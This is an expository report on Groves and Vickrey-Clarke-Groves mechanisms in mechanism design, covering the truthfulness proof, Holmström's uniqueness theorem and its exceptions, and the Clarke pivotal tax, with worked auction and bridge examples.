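# Groves mechanisms and the VCG family: how the taxes are constrained and why their total matters

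## The decision, the private values and the taxes

A Groves mechanism is a rule for making a group decision when each member alone knows what the options are worth to them. Every member reports a value, in money, for every option. The rule selects the option with the highest total reported value and sets a tax for each member so that no member can do better than report the truth, whatever the others report. Groves mechanisms, also called the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) family, differ only in the sums they collect from each member or hand out. They are a standard topic in mechanism design, the branch of economics and game theory that starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested people will bring it about. Typical applications are auctions, deciding whether to build a bridge, and allocating take-off slots among airlines.

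Vickrey, Clarke and Groves wrote their papers for rather different purposes. In 1954 Paul Samuelson had argued that people would always have a selfish reason to misstate what a public good is worth to them, and many economists concluded that there was no point in looking for a remedy, according to Tideman and Plassmann (2016) in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*. The remedy came from the study of auctions. In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, William Vickrey (1961) analysed a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, and showed that each bidder should bid their true value. Stamp dealers had used this method in the nineteenth century, according to Lucking-Reiley (2000) in *Vickrey Auctions in Practice*. Edward Clarke (1971), then a doctoral student, found a system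 of charges that gives people the same reason to be truthful about public goods, which he described in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*. Gordon Tullock accepted the paper for the journal *Public Choice* and admitted that he hadn't understood it, but thought it was important if it was right, according to Tideman (2013) in *Tullock, Tideman, and the Origins of the Demand-Revealing Process*. In *Incentives in Teams*, Theodore Groves (1973) studied the head of a large firm who depends on division managers for information. By Tideman and Plassmann's account, Groves and Martin Loeb arrived at Clarke's mechanism in 1975 without knowing of his work, and Groves described the general family a year later.

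### Agents, types and taxes

The formal model has few parts, and Guo, Markakis and colleagues (2012), in *Undominated Groves Mechanisms*, set it out in a form that later work can share. There are n agents, at least two of them, and a set D of possible decisions, of which the group must take one. Each agent i has a type, written θ_i: the private information that fixes what every decision is worth to that agent. The valuation v_i(d, θ_i) is the worth of decision d to agent i in money, and it may be negative. Each agent reports a type, true or false. A mechanism is then a pair of functions of the reports: a decision rule f, which gives the decision, and a tax rule t, which gives a tax t_i for each agent. Agent i ends up with

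utility = v_i(the chosen decision, agent i's true type) − t_i.

An agent's report affects both the decision and the tax, but the agent's value for the decision depends on its true type, which nobody else can see.

A positive t_i is money the agent pays, and a negative t_i is money the agent receives. The sign convention varies across the literature, so readers should check it first. *Welfare Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (Apt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2008), by the same four people as the 2012 team, uses the opposite sign. A mechanism in that paper avoids outside funding when its taxes sum to zero or less, whereas in this report the sum must be zero or more.

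Economists call utility of this form quasilinear because it is linear in money, while the valuation can take any shape. This implies that a person's valuation does not depend on their wealth. A bridge worth 70 to someone is worth 70 whether that person has just paid nothing or 60. The assumption is reasonable when the sums are small relative to a person's income, but much less so for a house or an expensive medical treatment. Clarke made it explicit by assuming that demand for the public good does not change with income.

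Taken literally, quasilinearity also makes an agent neutral toward risk, indifferent between a certain tax of 10 and a coin toss between 0 and 20. Vickrey needed an assumption like this to work out how people bid when they must guess one another's bids. The central property of Groves mechanisms requires less, because if the truth is at least as good as a lie whatever the others report, a cautious agent has no more reason to lie than a bold one. But Tideman and Plassmann cite work by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra showing that truthful bidding can break down in the second-price auction when the object for sale is itself a kind of lottery ticket and bidders weigh probabilities in a non-standard way.

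Adding valuations across people also assumes that a unit of money counts the same whoever holds it. Green and Laffont (1977) state this as an explicit condition, equal marginal utility of income, in *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*. A poor person who would pay 10 for something therefore ranks below a rich person who would pay 20, even if the poor person needs it more, and the mechanism does not correct for this.

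These assumptions widen the designer's choice of truthful rules. A theorem of Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite from the 1970s, which Novikov (2026) restates in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, concerns rules that choose among three or more outcomes when people may rank the outcomes in any order. If every outcome is possible under such a rule and nobody can ever gain by lying, the rule is a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking decides the outcome. Useful truthful rules therefore exist only where something is known in advance about people's preferences. Under quasilinear utility, the designer knows that everyone prefers a lower tax and trades money against the decision at a fixed rate.

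### An object and a bridge

This report uses two small examples throughout. In the first, a single object must go to one of three agents. Agent 1 values it at 10, agent 2 at 7 and agent 3 at 4, and an agent who does not get it has a valuation of zero.

In the second example, three people must decide whether to build a bridge that costs 90. If they build it, each pays a share of 30.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total |
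|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth of the bridge | 70 | 15 | 10 | 95 |
| Share of the cost | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Valuation of building | 40 | −15 | −20 | 5 |

Green and Laffont also subtract an equal share of a project's cost from everyone's value and then treat the project as free. (They mention an alternative, which is to add the government as an extra player whose valuation of the project is minus its cost.) The shares of 30 are part of the valuations and are not taxes in the sense used here, so any tax t_i comes on top of them.

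### Efficient, truthful, surplus, deficit

A mechanism is efficient if it always selects the decision with the highest sum of valuations, excluding taxes. For the object, the efficient decision is to give it to agent 1, and the highest total value, written S, is 10. Giving it to agent 2 would lower the total by 3. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020), in its background paper on auction theory, similarly describes the purpose of an auction as creating value by getting the object to the buyer who can make the best use of it. For the bridge, building gives a total of 5 and not building gives 0, so building is efficient and S is 5.

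An efficient decision can leave some agents worse off. Agents 2 and 3 lose 15 and 20 from the bridge, and they would defeat it by two to one in a majority vote, which ignores how strongly agent 1 is in favour.

A mechanism is truthful if, for every agent, reporting the true type is at least as good as any other report, whatever the others report. Such a mechanism is also called "strategy-proof" or "dominant-strategy incentive compatible". A common weaker requirement is that the truth be best on average, given some shared belief about how likely the other agents' types are. Under the stronger requirement, an agent needs no beliefs about the others, and Vickrey saw a practical benefit in that. Bidders need only work out what the article is worth to them, which saves them the effort of studying the market and their rivals' tactics.

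The total tax is the sum of all agents' taxes at a given set of reports. If it is positive, the mechanism runs a surplus; if negative, a deficit, which somebody outside the group has to cover. The same mechanism can run a surplus at one set of reports and a deficit at another. Since taxes come straight out of utility, the agents together end up with

sum of utilities = sum of valuations − total tax,

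which under an efficient mechanism with truthful reports is S minus the total tax. Whether a surplus is welcome depends on who gets it. If a seller owned the object, the surplus is the seller's revenue and perhaps the reason for holding the auction. Guo and colleagues are interested in the other situation, where no one profits from the payments: neighbours deciding on a bridge, or airlines sharing slots that nobody sells. There the group has made the best decision and then thrown part of the gain away. A deficit has its own trouble. Vickrey's 1961 paper also contains a scheme for a public agency that buys from all sellers and sells to all buyers on terms that make honest reporting worthwhile. The agency pays out more than it takes in, and Vickrey doubted that the scheme could ever justify the cost in public money.

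### Why asking fails, and why charging people what they report fails

Taxes would be unnecessary if people reported their values truthfully without them. Suppose the three agents report what the object is worth to them, the highest report wins, and nobody pays. Agent 3, who values the object at 4, loses nothing by reporting 1,000. Agents 1 and 2 can exaggerate too, so the object may not go to the agent who values it most.

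In the bridge example, agents can gain by either understating or overstating their values. Under truthful reports the total is 5, so the bridge is built and agent 2 loses 15. If agent 2 reports that the bridge is worth 5 rather than 15, its reported valuation of building falls from −15 to −25, the total falls to −5, and the bridge is not built. Agent 1, who would gain 40 from the bridge, then has good reason to overstate what the bridge is worth to it. In both cases, an agent can change the decision through its report without paying anything.

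An obvious fix is to make people pay what they report. For the object, this is the ordinary sealed-bid auction, in which the winner pays the winning bid. Agent 1 has no reason to bid 10, since winning at 10 leaves a gain of zero. Agent 1 would ideally bid slightly over 7, but does not know the other agents' values. Vickrey showed that if the N bidders' values all come from the same range starting at zero, with every amount equally likely, each bids (N − 1)/N of their value in equilibrium. With three bidders that fraction is two thirds, so the bids would be about 6.67, 4.67 and 2.67.

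Everyone here bids less than their true value, but the object still goes to agent 1 because they all shade their bids in the same proportion. Bidders shade by different proportions when others expect different things of them or when they misjudge the situation, and Vickrey showed that the object may then go to someone who values it less. If agent 1 thinks the other two are weak competitors and bids 6 while agent 2 bids 6.5, agent 2 wins and the group loses 3. Charging people their own bids therefore always distorts the reports and sometimes also leads to the wrong decision.

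The damage is worse for the bridge. Suppose that instead of paying equal shares of 30, the agents split the cost of 90 in proportion to their reported values, and the bridge is built only if the reports total at least 90. Honest reports of 70, 15 and 10 total 95, so if the others are honest, each agent can lower its share by reporting up to 5 less than its true value, and the bridge will still be built.

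- Agent 1 pays about 66.3 under honest reports and gains 3.7. By reporting 65 when the others are honest, agent 1 still gets the bridge, pays 65 and gains 5.
- Agent 2 can report 10 instead of 15 and raise a gain of 0.8 to 5.
- Agent 3 can report 5 instead of 10 and raise a gain of 0.5 to 5.

If all three do this, the reports come to 80 and the bridge is not built, even though it was worth building. Economists call this the free-rider problem. Clarke analysed it for a public good that can be supplied in any quantity, with each person's price proportional to their stated demand. Even people who don't try to outguess one another settle on a stable quantity that is too small, and if one of them starts to act strategically, the quantity falls further. Groves found the problem inside firms as well, where the head's decision depends partly on what a division manager reports, and a false report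 may raise the division's profit while lowering the firm's.

When reports are free, agents can influence the decision without bearing the losses they impose on others. When agents pay what they report, they can lower their own price by reporting less than their true value. Vickrey's second-price auction avoids both problems because agent 1's bid determines whether agent 1 wins, but agent 2's bid sets the price of 7. Groves mechanisms extend this idea to any set of decisions, with a tax that depends on an agent's own report only through its effect on the decision.

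### The designer's order of work

The designer first writes a tax that makes truth every agent's best report, and finds which part of it remains free. That part is one term per agent, computed without that agent's own report. The designer next decides whether the tax may ever pay money out, and chooses the free terms accordingly. Only then can the designer add up the taxes at each set of reports and see whether there is a surplus, a deficit or an exact balance. If agents are free to stay away, the designer must also check that none would prefer to, and meeting this condition can again require outside money. If there is a surplus, the designer must work out how much of it can go back to the agents without giving them a new reason to lie. If the taxes must balance exactly, the designer may have to give up some efficiency or settle for a weaker form of truthfulness.

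## Writing a tax that makes truth the best report

What separates agent i's aim from the group's is the worth of the decision to the other agents, and a designer can make up that difference in money by paying each agent a sum equal to the others' reported value of the chosen decision. Agent i's utility is then

v_i(the chosen decision, agent i's true type) + the others' reported value of the chosen decision,

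which is the group's total. If some decision is worth 5 more to the others, it is now worth 5 more to agent i as well.

Paying out such sums is expensive, so the designer will want some of the money back. Taking it back does no harm as long as the amount collected from agent i does not depend on agent i's own report. With h_i standing for that amount, the Groves tax is

t_i = h_i(the others' reports) − the others' reported value of the chosen decision.

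The function h_i, called the Groves term, may be a constant or any formula in the others' reports, and it may differ from agent to agent. A Groves mechanism is an efficient decision rule together with taxes of this form. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham point out in *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms* that the name "VCG" can mislead, because some people use it for the whole class, but more recently it has come to mean only the member with Clarke's choice of h_i.

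### The proof

Take agent i with its true type, and let the others report whatever they like, honestly or not. For every decision d, define

W(d) = v_i(d, agent i's true type) + the others' reported value of d.

If the rule chooses d, agent i's utility is W(d) − h_i. Given the others' reports, h_i is a fixed number, so agent i's utility is highest when the rule chooses the decision with the highest W(d).

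Agent i influences the decision only through its report, and the rule picks the decision with the highest sum of reported valuations. If agent i reports the truth, that sum is W(d) for every d, so the rule picks the decision agent i would have picked. No other report can lead to a higher W(d). This holds for every agent and whatever the others report, so telling the truth is always at least as good as lying.

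The proof does not assume that the others are honest. Suppose agent 2, whose value for the object is 7, falsely reports 12, and the designer has set every h_i to zero. If agent 1 truthfully reports 10, agent 2 wins and agent 1 receives a transfer of 12. If agent 1 instead reports 13, it wins an object worth 10 to it and receives no transfer, so it is better off reporting truthfully.

The proof requires that h_i not depend on agent i's own report. Suppose the designer sets h_1 to half of whatever agent 1 reports. If everyone is honest, agent 1 wins the object and pays 5, for a net gain of 5. If agent 1 reports 0 instead, it pays nothing and receives 7, agent 2's value for the object, but the object goes to agent 2, who values it less.

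According to Holmström's *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* (1979), Groves's 1973 paper allowed only partial communication, and this form of the result, for agents who can communicate fully, comes from Groves and Loeb. Clarke had earlier proved it for the case where a single number describes each agent's valuation.

### The object and the bridge with every h_i at zero

In the object example, agent 1 wins under truthful reports. The total value of that decision is 0 when we exclude agent 1's value, and 10 when we exclude agent 2's or agent 3's.

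| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation of the decision | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Tax | 0 | −10 | −10 | −20 |
| Utility | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

Every agent ends up with 10, the highest possible total value. Agent 2 could win the object by reporting 12, but it would then get an object worth 7 to it and lose a payment of 10. Agent 1 could report 5 and let agent 2 win, but it would receive only 7.

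The bridge works the same way, although here one agent has to pay. With valuations of 40, −15 and −20, the bridge is worth −35 to agents 2 and 3 together, so agent 1 pays a tax of 35. Agent 2 receives 20 and agent 3 receives 25. Each agent ends up with 5, which is again the best total value, and the total tax is −10. Agents 2 and 3 now gain from the bridge, and agent 2 no longer has a reason to understate its value, because blocking the bridge that way would leave it with 0 rather than 5.

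With every h_i at zero, the total tax is −(n − 1) times S, because the designer pays each agent's valuation once to each of the other n − 1 agents. With three agents, the designer pays out twice the value of the decision. No group could afford this for long, which raises the question of whether a quite different formula could be truthful and efficient for less.

### Prices for decisions

Suppose that, with the others' reports held fixed, two reports by agent i lead to the same decision but different taxes. If the report with the higher tax were the true one, agent i would gain by sending the other. In any truthful mechanism, therefore, the others' reports determine a single tax on agent i for each decision, and agent i's report in effect chooses from this price list.

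In a Groves mechanism, the price of a decision is h_i minus what that decision is worth to the others. If agents 2 and 3 report 7 and 4, agent 1's price for getting the object is 7 higher than its price for not getting it. If the difference were 8, an agent 1 with a value of 7.5 would decline the object, although it values the object more than anyone else does. If the difference were 6, an agent 1 with a value of 6.5 would take the object, although agent 2 values it more. The same reasoning rules out any difference other than 7, even 7.01 or 6.99, provided that agent 1's value can fall between that difference and 7.

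Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that if agents may have any valuations, every mechanism that is both efficient and truthful is a Groves mechanism. They proved the same for the case in which agents may have any continuous valuations. But a designer can usually rule out some valuations, such as a negative value for a free object, or a value for a bridge that rises and falls wildly with its length. Each valuation ruled out is one fewer lie to guard against, so other taxes might become possible. Mark Walker showed in 1978 that ruling out all but concave valuations, in which each further unit of the good is worth no more than the one before, does not make other taxes possible. Holmström then settled the question for a much wider range of cases.

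### From one number to any smooth path

In the simplest case a single number x describes agent i's type, and the decision, the valuations and the tax all change smoothly with the number m that the agent reports. At the truthful report, m = x, two conditions hold:

- Agent i cannot gain by changing m slightly, so the change in its own valuation minus the change in its tax is zero.
- The group cannot gain either, since the decision is efficient, so the change in agent i's valuation plus the change in the others' value is zero.

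Subtracting one condition from the other shows that the change in the tax equals minus the change in the others' value. Adding up these changes over m gives the Groves tax, which is minus the others' value plus a constant that may depend on the others' reports but not on m. Holmström gives this derivation in a footnote. Laffont and Maskin's *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* (1980) builds a whole method on it, in which the Groves terms are constants of integration.

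The argument has a weakness because decisions often jump. When agent 1's report passes 7, the object moves from agent 2 to agent 1 all at once. Holmström's proof allows for such jumps and for types that a single number can't describe.

The proof starts with any efficient and truthful mechanism. Let h_i be its tax on agent i plus the others' reported value of the chosen decision. Any tax can be written this way, so h_i could still depend on agent i's own report, and the proof must show that it doesn't.

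Fix the others' reports and take any two possible types of agent i. Suppose that a path of possible types joins them, with positions y running from 0 at one type to 1 at the other. Let V(m, y) be the group's total value when agent i's true type lies at position y and it reports the type at position m. It consists of agent i's true valuation of the decision that results plus the others' reported value of that decision. For every y,

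- V(m, y) is highest at m = y, because the decision rule is efficient;
- V(m, y) − h(m) is highest at m = y, because the mechanism is truthful.

Here h(m) is h_i at the report m, S(y) = V(y, y) is the group's total under truthful reporting, and U(y) = V(y, y) − h(y) is agent i's utility. Then h(y) = S(y) − U(y), so h is constant if S and U always change by the same amount.

To compare them, hold the report at y and let the true type move to a nearby z. The group's total is then V(y, z). It can't exceed S(z), the best total for type z, and it equals S(z) when z = y. The difference V(y, z) − S(z) therefore peaks at z = y, where its slope is zero if the functions are smooth. So S(z) and V(y, z) have the same slope in z at that point. Similarly, agent i's utility from the unchanged report, V(y, z) − h(y), never exceeds U(z) and equals it at z = y. Since h(y) does not change with z, U(z) also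 has the same slope as V(y, z) there. S and U therefore have equal slopes, so their difference, h, has a slope of zero.

When an agent's type changes slightly, its utility and the group's total both change by the same amount as its valuation of the decision already chosen. Switching to a new decision adds nothing at that moment, because the switch comes where the old and new decisions are equally good. When the others value the object at 7 and 4, the group's total stays at 7 as agent 1's value rises from 0 to 7, and then rises one for one with that value. Under every truthful and efficient mechanism, agent 1's utility is also flat up to 7 and then rises one for one, so the difference between the group's total and agent 1's utility stays constant as agent 1's value changes.

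S and U may still have kinks, as they do at 7, where there is no slope to compare. Holmström handles these by requiring that valuations change along the path at no more than some fixed rate K. Neither S nor U can then change faster than K, so h cannot change faster than 2K. A function with such a limit has no jumps and has a slope at almost every point, and if that slope is zero wherever it exists, the function is constant. So h_i is the same at both ends of the path. If a path of this kind joins every pair of types, h_i does not depend on agent i's report, and the mechanism is a Groves mechanism.

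### Which sets of valuations qualify

Holmström calls a set of valuations "smoothly connected" if a path of this kind joins any two members. The path must stay inside the set, the value of every decision must change smoothly along it, and the rate of change must stay below some limit for the decisions that the rule chooses on the way. (He thought the last condition might follow from the others, but left that open.)

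All convex sets qualify. A set of valuations is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. The path between two valuations can then be a straight line. At position y, the valuation is 1 − y times the first plus y times the second, so the value of each decision changes at a constant rate. If there are finitely many decisions, the largest of these rates serves as the limit. If there are infinitely many, Holmström shows that a decision whose value changes at an enormous rate could be best only at an endpoint of the path, so the rates of the chosen decisions still have a limit.

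Most natural assumptions about values give convex sets. If an agent's value for an object can be anything from 0 to 100, the average of two possible values is a possible value, and the same is true for valuations of a bridge from −30 upwards. The sets of all continuous valuations, all concave valuations and all concave quadratic ones are convex as well, so Holmström's theorem contains the results of Laffont and Green and of Walker. It also covers the auctions and public projects that Guo and colleagues study, which is why they look for better taxes only among Groves mechanisms. (Whether an individual valuation is concave or convex is a separate matter from whether the set of valuations is convex.)

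Later papers generalized the theorem. Carbajal (2010), in *On the uniqueness of Groves mechanisms and the payoff equivalence principle*, gives a necessary and sufficient condition that allows valuations that are not smooth. *Endogenous shareholding auctions* (2026) applies the theorem to decisions that carry a cost, with what it calls a superficial modification. Yoon (2020), in *The uniqueness of dynamic Groves mechanisms on restricted domains*, extends it to groups that decide repeatedly while their types change. The tax has the same form, but uses the expected discounted sum of the others' present and future valuations instead of their value for a single decision. Reporting truthfully is then best in every period, whatever the others' types, if the others are truthful too.

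A designer gains only limited freedom by requiring truth to be the best report just on average over the others' types. Yoon cites work by Steven Williams and by Vijay Krishna and Motty Perry showing that, under certain assumptions about the possible types, every efficient mechanism that meets this weaker requirement gives each agent the same average utility as some Groves mechanism. The taxes in the two mechanisms can differ at particular reports, but each agent's expected tax is the same.

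### Where there are gaps between the possible values

Groves taxes may not be the only ones that make truth the best report if the possible types lie too far apart. Suppose an object costs nothing to supply, and the designer knows that the only bidder values it at either 0 or 10. The designer offers it at a price of 4. A bidder with a value of 10 accepts and gains 6, while a bidder with a value of 0 declines. Both report truthfully, and the bidder gets the object whenever it is worth anything to them. This is not a Groves tax, because with no other agents a Groves tax would be the same whether or not the bidder takes the object, and here it is 4 in one case and 0 in the other.

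Now suppose that the value may be any number from 0 to 10. A bidder with a value of 3 should get the object, but at a price of 4 it will report 0 and go without. Any positive price turns away bidders with positive values below it, so if a bidder who declines pays nothing, the price must be 0. If the possible values instead have a gap, such as 0 and everything from 5 to 10, any price up to 5 works.

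Excluding some types can give the designer more freedom or less. Agents have fewer lies to choose from, but, as a referee pointed out to Laffont and Maskin, a smaller set of types also leaves fewer mechanisms to consider. Going from all values between 0 and 10 to just the two end values allows taxes outside the Groves family. If the designer then excludes 0 as well, the bidder has only one possible type and one possible tax, which is trivially a Groves tax.

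*Characterization of Revenue Equivalence* (Heydenreich, Müller and colleagues, 2007) gives an exact test for this kind of freedom. Suppose the others' reports are fixed and a and b are two possible decisions. The price of b can exceed the price of a by at most the smallest margin by which any type assigned b prefers it to a, or that type would switch. The same reasoning limits how far the price of a can exceed the price of b. If the two limits add up to zero, the price difference is fixed, and otherwise their sum is the amount of slack. For the bidder with a value of 0 or 10, the price of having the object can exceed the price of not having it by at most 10, and the price of not having it can exceed the price of having it by at most 0, so the slack is 10. If every value in between is possible, some bidders who get the object value it at almost nothing, so both limits are 0 and the slack disappears.

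With three or more decisions, a chain of comparisons, from a to c and then from c to b, can also limit the price difference between a and b, and the tightest chain sets the limit. Such chains can remove the slack even when the types are isolated points. In one example with three decisions, an agent has only three possible types, yet the decision rule allows only one set of price differences.

The same paper also relaxes Holmström's condition for most practical cases. If the number of decisions is finite and valuations change continuously with the type, the set of types need only be connected (all in one piece), without smooth paths between types. The result also covers rules that aren't efficient. For any rule that some tax makes truthful, two such taxes can differ only by a term that doesn't depend on the agent's own report.

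Money comes in cents, so there are always gaps between possible values. Brown University's *Uniqueness of the VCG Mechanism* (2020) works through an auction in which all values are whole numbers. A sole highest bidder pays the second-highest bid plus 1/2, and if several bidders tie, the winner pays its own bid. With values of 10, 7 and 4, the winner pays 7.5. This is truthful because nobody can have a value strictly between 7 and 8, and any other surcharge between 0 and 1 would also work. The surcharge is always smaller than the step between possible values, so it is less than a cent if bidders count in cents. For a single object, the theorem is therefore very nearly true even where gaps keep it from being exactly true.

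### A kink instead of a gap

Holmström's own counterexample has no gaps. There are two agents, and the decision d can be any number from 0 to 1. Agent 1's type x is also a number from 0 to 1, and its valuation has a kink at d = x.

Suppose agent 1 does not mind any decision d up to x, but loses 1 for every unit by which d exceeds x, while agent 2 gains 1/2 for every unit of d. The total value rises at a rate of 1/2 until d reaches x and then falls at a rate of 1/2, so the efficient decision is always d = x. With h_1 = 0, the Groves tax pays agent 1 half of d, which is half of its report. Now suppose the designer also pays agent 1 a quarter of its report. If agent 1 reports less than x, it gives up 3/4 in payments for every unit of understatement. If it reports more than x, it gains 3/4 per unit in payments but loses 1 per unit from the decision, so truth is still the best report. But the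 extra quarter depends on agent 1's own report, so the tax is outside the Groves family.

The proof fails because it compares slopes at the chosen decision, where agent 1's valuation has a kink and therefore no slope. The valuation changes at one rate below the kink and at another above it, which allows more than one tax. The average of two such valuations has two kinks, so the set of valuations is not convex. Heydenreich and colleagues' result implies that the example depends on the infinite number of decisions. If d could take only the values 0, 1/2 and 1, the efficient decision would switch from one value to the next at exact points, and these would determine the price differences again.

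Kinked valuations are fairly common, for example when someone needs a certain capacity and has no use for more. The theorem fails for them only when the efficient decision follows the kink across a continuous range of types and no other valuations are possible. If the designer also allows weighted averages of these valuations, the set becomes convex, and the Groves family is again the only one that makes truth the best report while choosing the efficient decision.

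### Using the gaps to raise revenue

A seller who knows where the gaps are can use them to earn more. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces* (Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm, 2025) lists some natural cases. An auctioneer of development rights may know that a bidder wants a site in one of two cities, San Francisco or New York, and will bid over $10 million for it, without knowing which city. Or the auctioneer may know that a firm will bid at least $5 million for a certain package if it bids for that package at all.

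The main example has two items, A and B. Bidder 2 wants B and values it at 3, and bidder 3 wants A and values it at 1. The seller knows that bidder 1 wants just one of the items and values it at 4 or more. Bidder 1 actually wants A and values it at 5, so the efficient decision gives A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2. How much can the seller charge bidder 1?

- Under the Clarke mechanism, bidder 1 pays 1, which is what its presence costs bidder 3.
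- A larger Groves term raises the tax to 2 but no further. Had bidder 1 wanted B, bidder 3 would have received A, and the same Groves term would have produced a tax of 4. If bidder 1's value for B were only 4, anything more would exceed it.
- Outside the Groves family, the seller can simply charge 4 for whichever item bidder 1 wins. Bidder 1 always values its item at 4 or more and has no use for the other, so it reports truthfully and the decision stays efficient.

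The price of 4 corresponds to a Groves term of 7 if bidder 1 wants A and 5 if it wants B. Prasad and colleagues prove that every truthful and efficient tax is an ordinary Groves tax within each connected piece of the set of types, though the Groves term may differ between pieces, as it does here. The differences have limits, because no type may gain by pretending to belong to another piece. Suppose bidder 1 might value A at 4 and B at 5 in a case where it should still get A. With both items priced at 4, it would gain nothing from A and 1 from B, so it would claim to want B. The seller has to lower the price of A to 3. Prasad and colleagues find the taxes that bring in the most revenue by treating the pieces as points on a map and the limits as distances, then computing shortest routes.

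A gap in the possible values does not always allow taxes outside the Groves family. Suppose that only the bidders know an object's quality, and that all their values lie close together, either near some high amount or near some low one. The possible combinations of values then form two separate clusters. But the others' reports determine which cluster agent i's value lies in, and within that cluster every value is possible. This is enough to rule out all taxes except Groves taxes.

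The extra revenue also depends on the seller being right about the bidders' values. If bidder 1 values A at only 3, it won't pay a price of 4, and A goes to bidder 3, who values it at 1. The Clarke tax doesn't require the seller to know these values.

### Weighted versions

A designer who is prepared to choose something other than the efficient decision gains surprisingly little freedom. The Groves argument still works if the designer multiplies each agent's valuation by a positive weight k_i, adds a fixed bonus C(d) to each decision and then picks the decision with the highest result. The corresponding tax is

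t_i = h_i(the others' reports) − (the others' weighted value of the chosen decision + its bonus) / k_i.

Agent i's utility is then the weighted total divided by k_i, minus h_i, so the agent again wants to maximise the same total as the rule. If agent 2's valuation counts double in the object example, the weighted values are 10, 14 and 4, and agent 2 wins. With a suitable h_2, it pays 5, the lowest value at which it would still have won. The group's total value is 3 below the maximum. A bonus of 8 for keeping the object unsold works like a reserve price of 8.

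Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that, as Novikov states the theorem, every truthful rule is of this weighted kind if there are at least three possible decisions, agents may have any valuations, and the rule can produce every decision. Some weights may be zero, and putting all the weight on one agent gives the dictatorship of Gibbard and Satterthwaite. *Mechanisms with Payments* also allows the designer to exclude decisions beforehand.

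Roberts's theorem makes a strong assumption, that agents may have any valuations. An agent who only cares about getting the object is indifferent between all the decisions that give it to someone else, and for such agents there are truthful rules outside Roberts's class. The theorem also fails when there are only two decisions. Majority voting on the bridge is truthful without any taxes, but it does not choose by a weighted sum of valuations. According to *Mechanism design with two alternatives in quasi-linear environments*, truthful rules for two decisions form a somewhat wider class under a mild condition, and adding an independence requirement narrows that class to weighted sums.

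### What remains to choose

Holmström regarded his theorem as a negative result. Groves taxes have some undesirable properties, notably that they need not add up to zero, and excluding some valuations does not usually make better taxes available. For a designer who insists on efficiency and truthfulness, and who can't rule out the values in between, each tax is settled except for its Groves term. In the object example, under truthful reports,

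t_1 = h_1(7, 4), t_2 = h_2(10, 4) − 10, t_3 = h_3(10, 7) − 10,

and all that the designer can still decide is what the functions h_1, h_2 and h_3 should be.

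## Choosing a tax that never pays money out

With every Groves term at zero, the designer pays each agent the others' reported value of the chosen decision. To avoid paying out, the designer needs an h_i at least as large as that payment. Setting h_i equal to the payment won't do, because agent i's report helps to determine the decision and so the payment. But the payment has a ceiling that depends only on the others: the best total they could get from any decision if agent i's valuation did not count. The Clarke mechanism is the Groves mechanism that sets h_i at this ceiling, which gives the tax

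t_i = the others' best total − the others' reported value of the chosen decision.

The chosen decision was also available to the other agents, so its total value to them can't exceed the best total they could have had. Every tax is therefore zero or positive, whatever the agents report. A mechanism with this property is called pay-only. Its total tax is never negative, so it never runs a deficit.

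### The taxes on the object and the bridge

| | Others' best total | Others' value of the chosen decision | Tax | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object, agent 1 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Object, agent 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Object, agent 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge, agent 1 | 0 | −35 | 35 | 5 |
| Bridge, agent 2 | 20 | 20 | 0 | −15 |
| Bridge, agent 3 | 25 | 25 | 0 | −20 |

If agent 1's valuation of the object did not count, agent 2 would get it, and the others' total value would be 7. Because agent 1 wins, their total is zero, so agent 1 pays 7, the second-highest value, as in Vickrey's auction. Leaving out agent 2 or agent 3 makes no difference, since agent 1 wins anyway. In the bridge example, agents 2 and 3 would choose not to build if the decision were theirs alone. The bridge is built because agent 1's valuation of 40 exceeds their combined loss of 35, and agent 1 pays 35 on top of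 its share of the cost.

An agent whose report changes the decision is pivotal. Only pivotal agents pay, so many economists call the Clarke mechanism the pivotal mechanism. When the choice is between yes and no, a pivotal agent's tax is the margin by which the others, taken together, prefer the opposite answer. The tax doesn't depend on how strongly the pivotal agent feels, so if the bridge were worth 700 to agent 1 instead of 70, the tax would still be 35.

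When there are many possible decisions, an agent can be pivotal by shifting the result a little. *Lectures on Public Goods Mechanisms* gives an example in which three friends, Archie, Betty and Veronica, decide how many guests to invite to a party. Their ideal numbers are 20, 40 and 60, and each loses half the square of the distance between the actual number and the ideal one. The efficient number is the average, 40. Without Archie, the other two would choose 50, and moving from 50 to 40 raises their combined loss from 100 to 200, so Archie pays 100. Veronica raises the number from 30 to 40 and also pays 100. Betty pays nothing because Archie and Veronica would choose 40 without her.

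A pivotal agent never does worse by paying the tax than by letting the others decide. Moving from the others' preferred decision to the chosen one lowers their total value by t_i. The chosen decision has the highest total value across all agents, so agent i must gain at least as much from the move as the others lose. For example, agent 1 gains 40 from having the bridge and pays 35. *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste* (Cavallo, 2006) gives a simpler limit: the tax lies between zero and the agent's reported value for the chosen decision. This holds in an auction, where losing the object is worth zero, but it can fail when an agent pays to prevent a loss.

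*A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) gives an example in which people pay taxes even though they reject the project. Three people would each contribute 10 to a project that costs 30 and is worth 4, 3 and 22 to them. The total value is 29, so they turn it down. Without the first person, the other two would have had a combined gain of 5 from the project, so the first person pays 5. By the same reasoning, the second pays 6. These taxes are smaller than the losses of 6 and 7 that the two avoided, but the group still pays 11 in total. Fryxell, in *A Solution to the Public Good Provision Problem*, argues that nobody should pay if nothing is produced, and proposes a variant of the mechanism for large populations that meets this standard.

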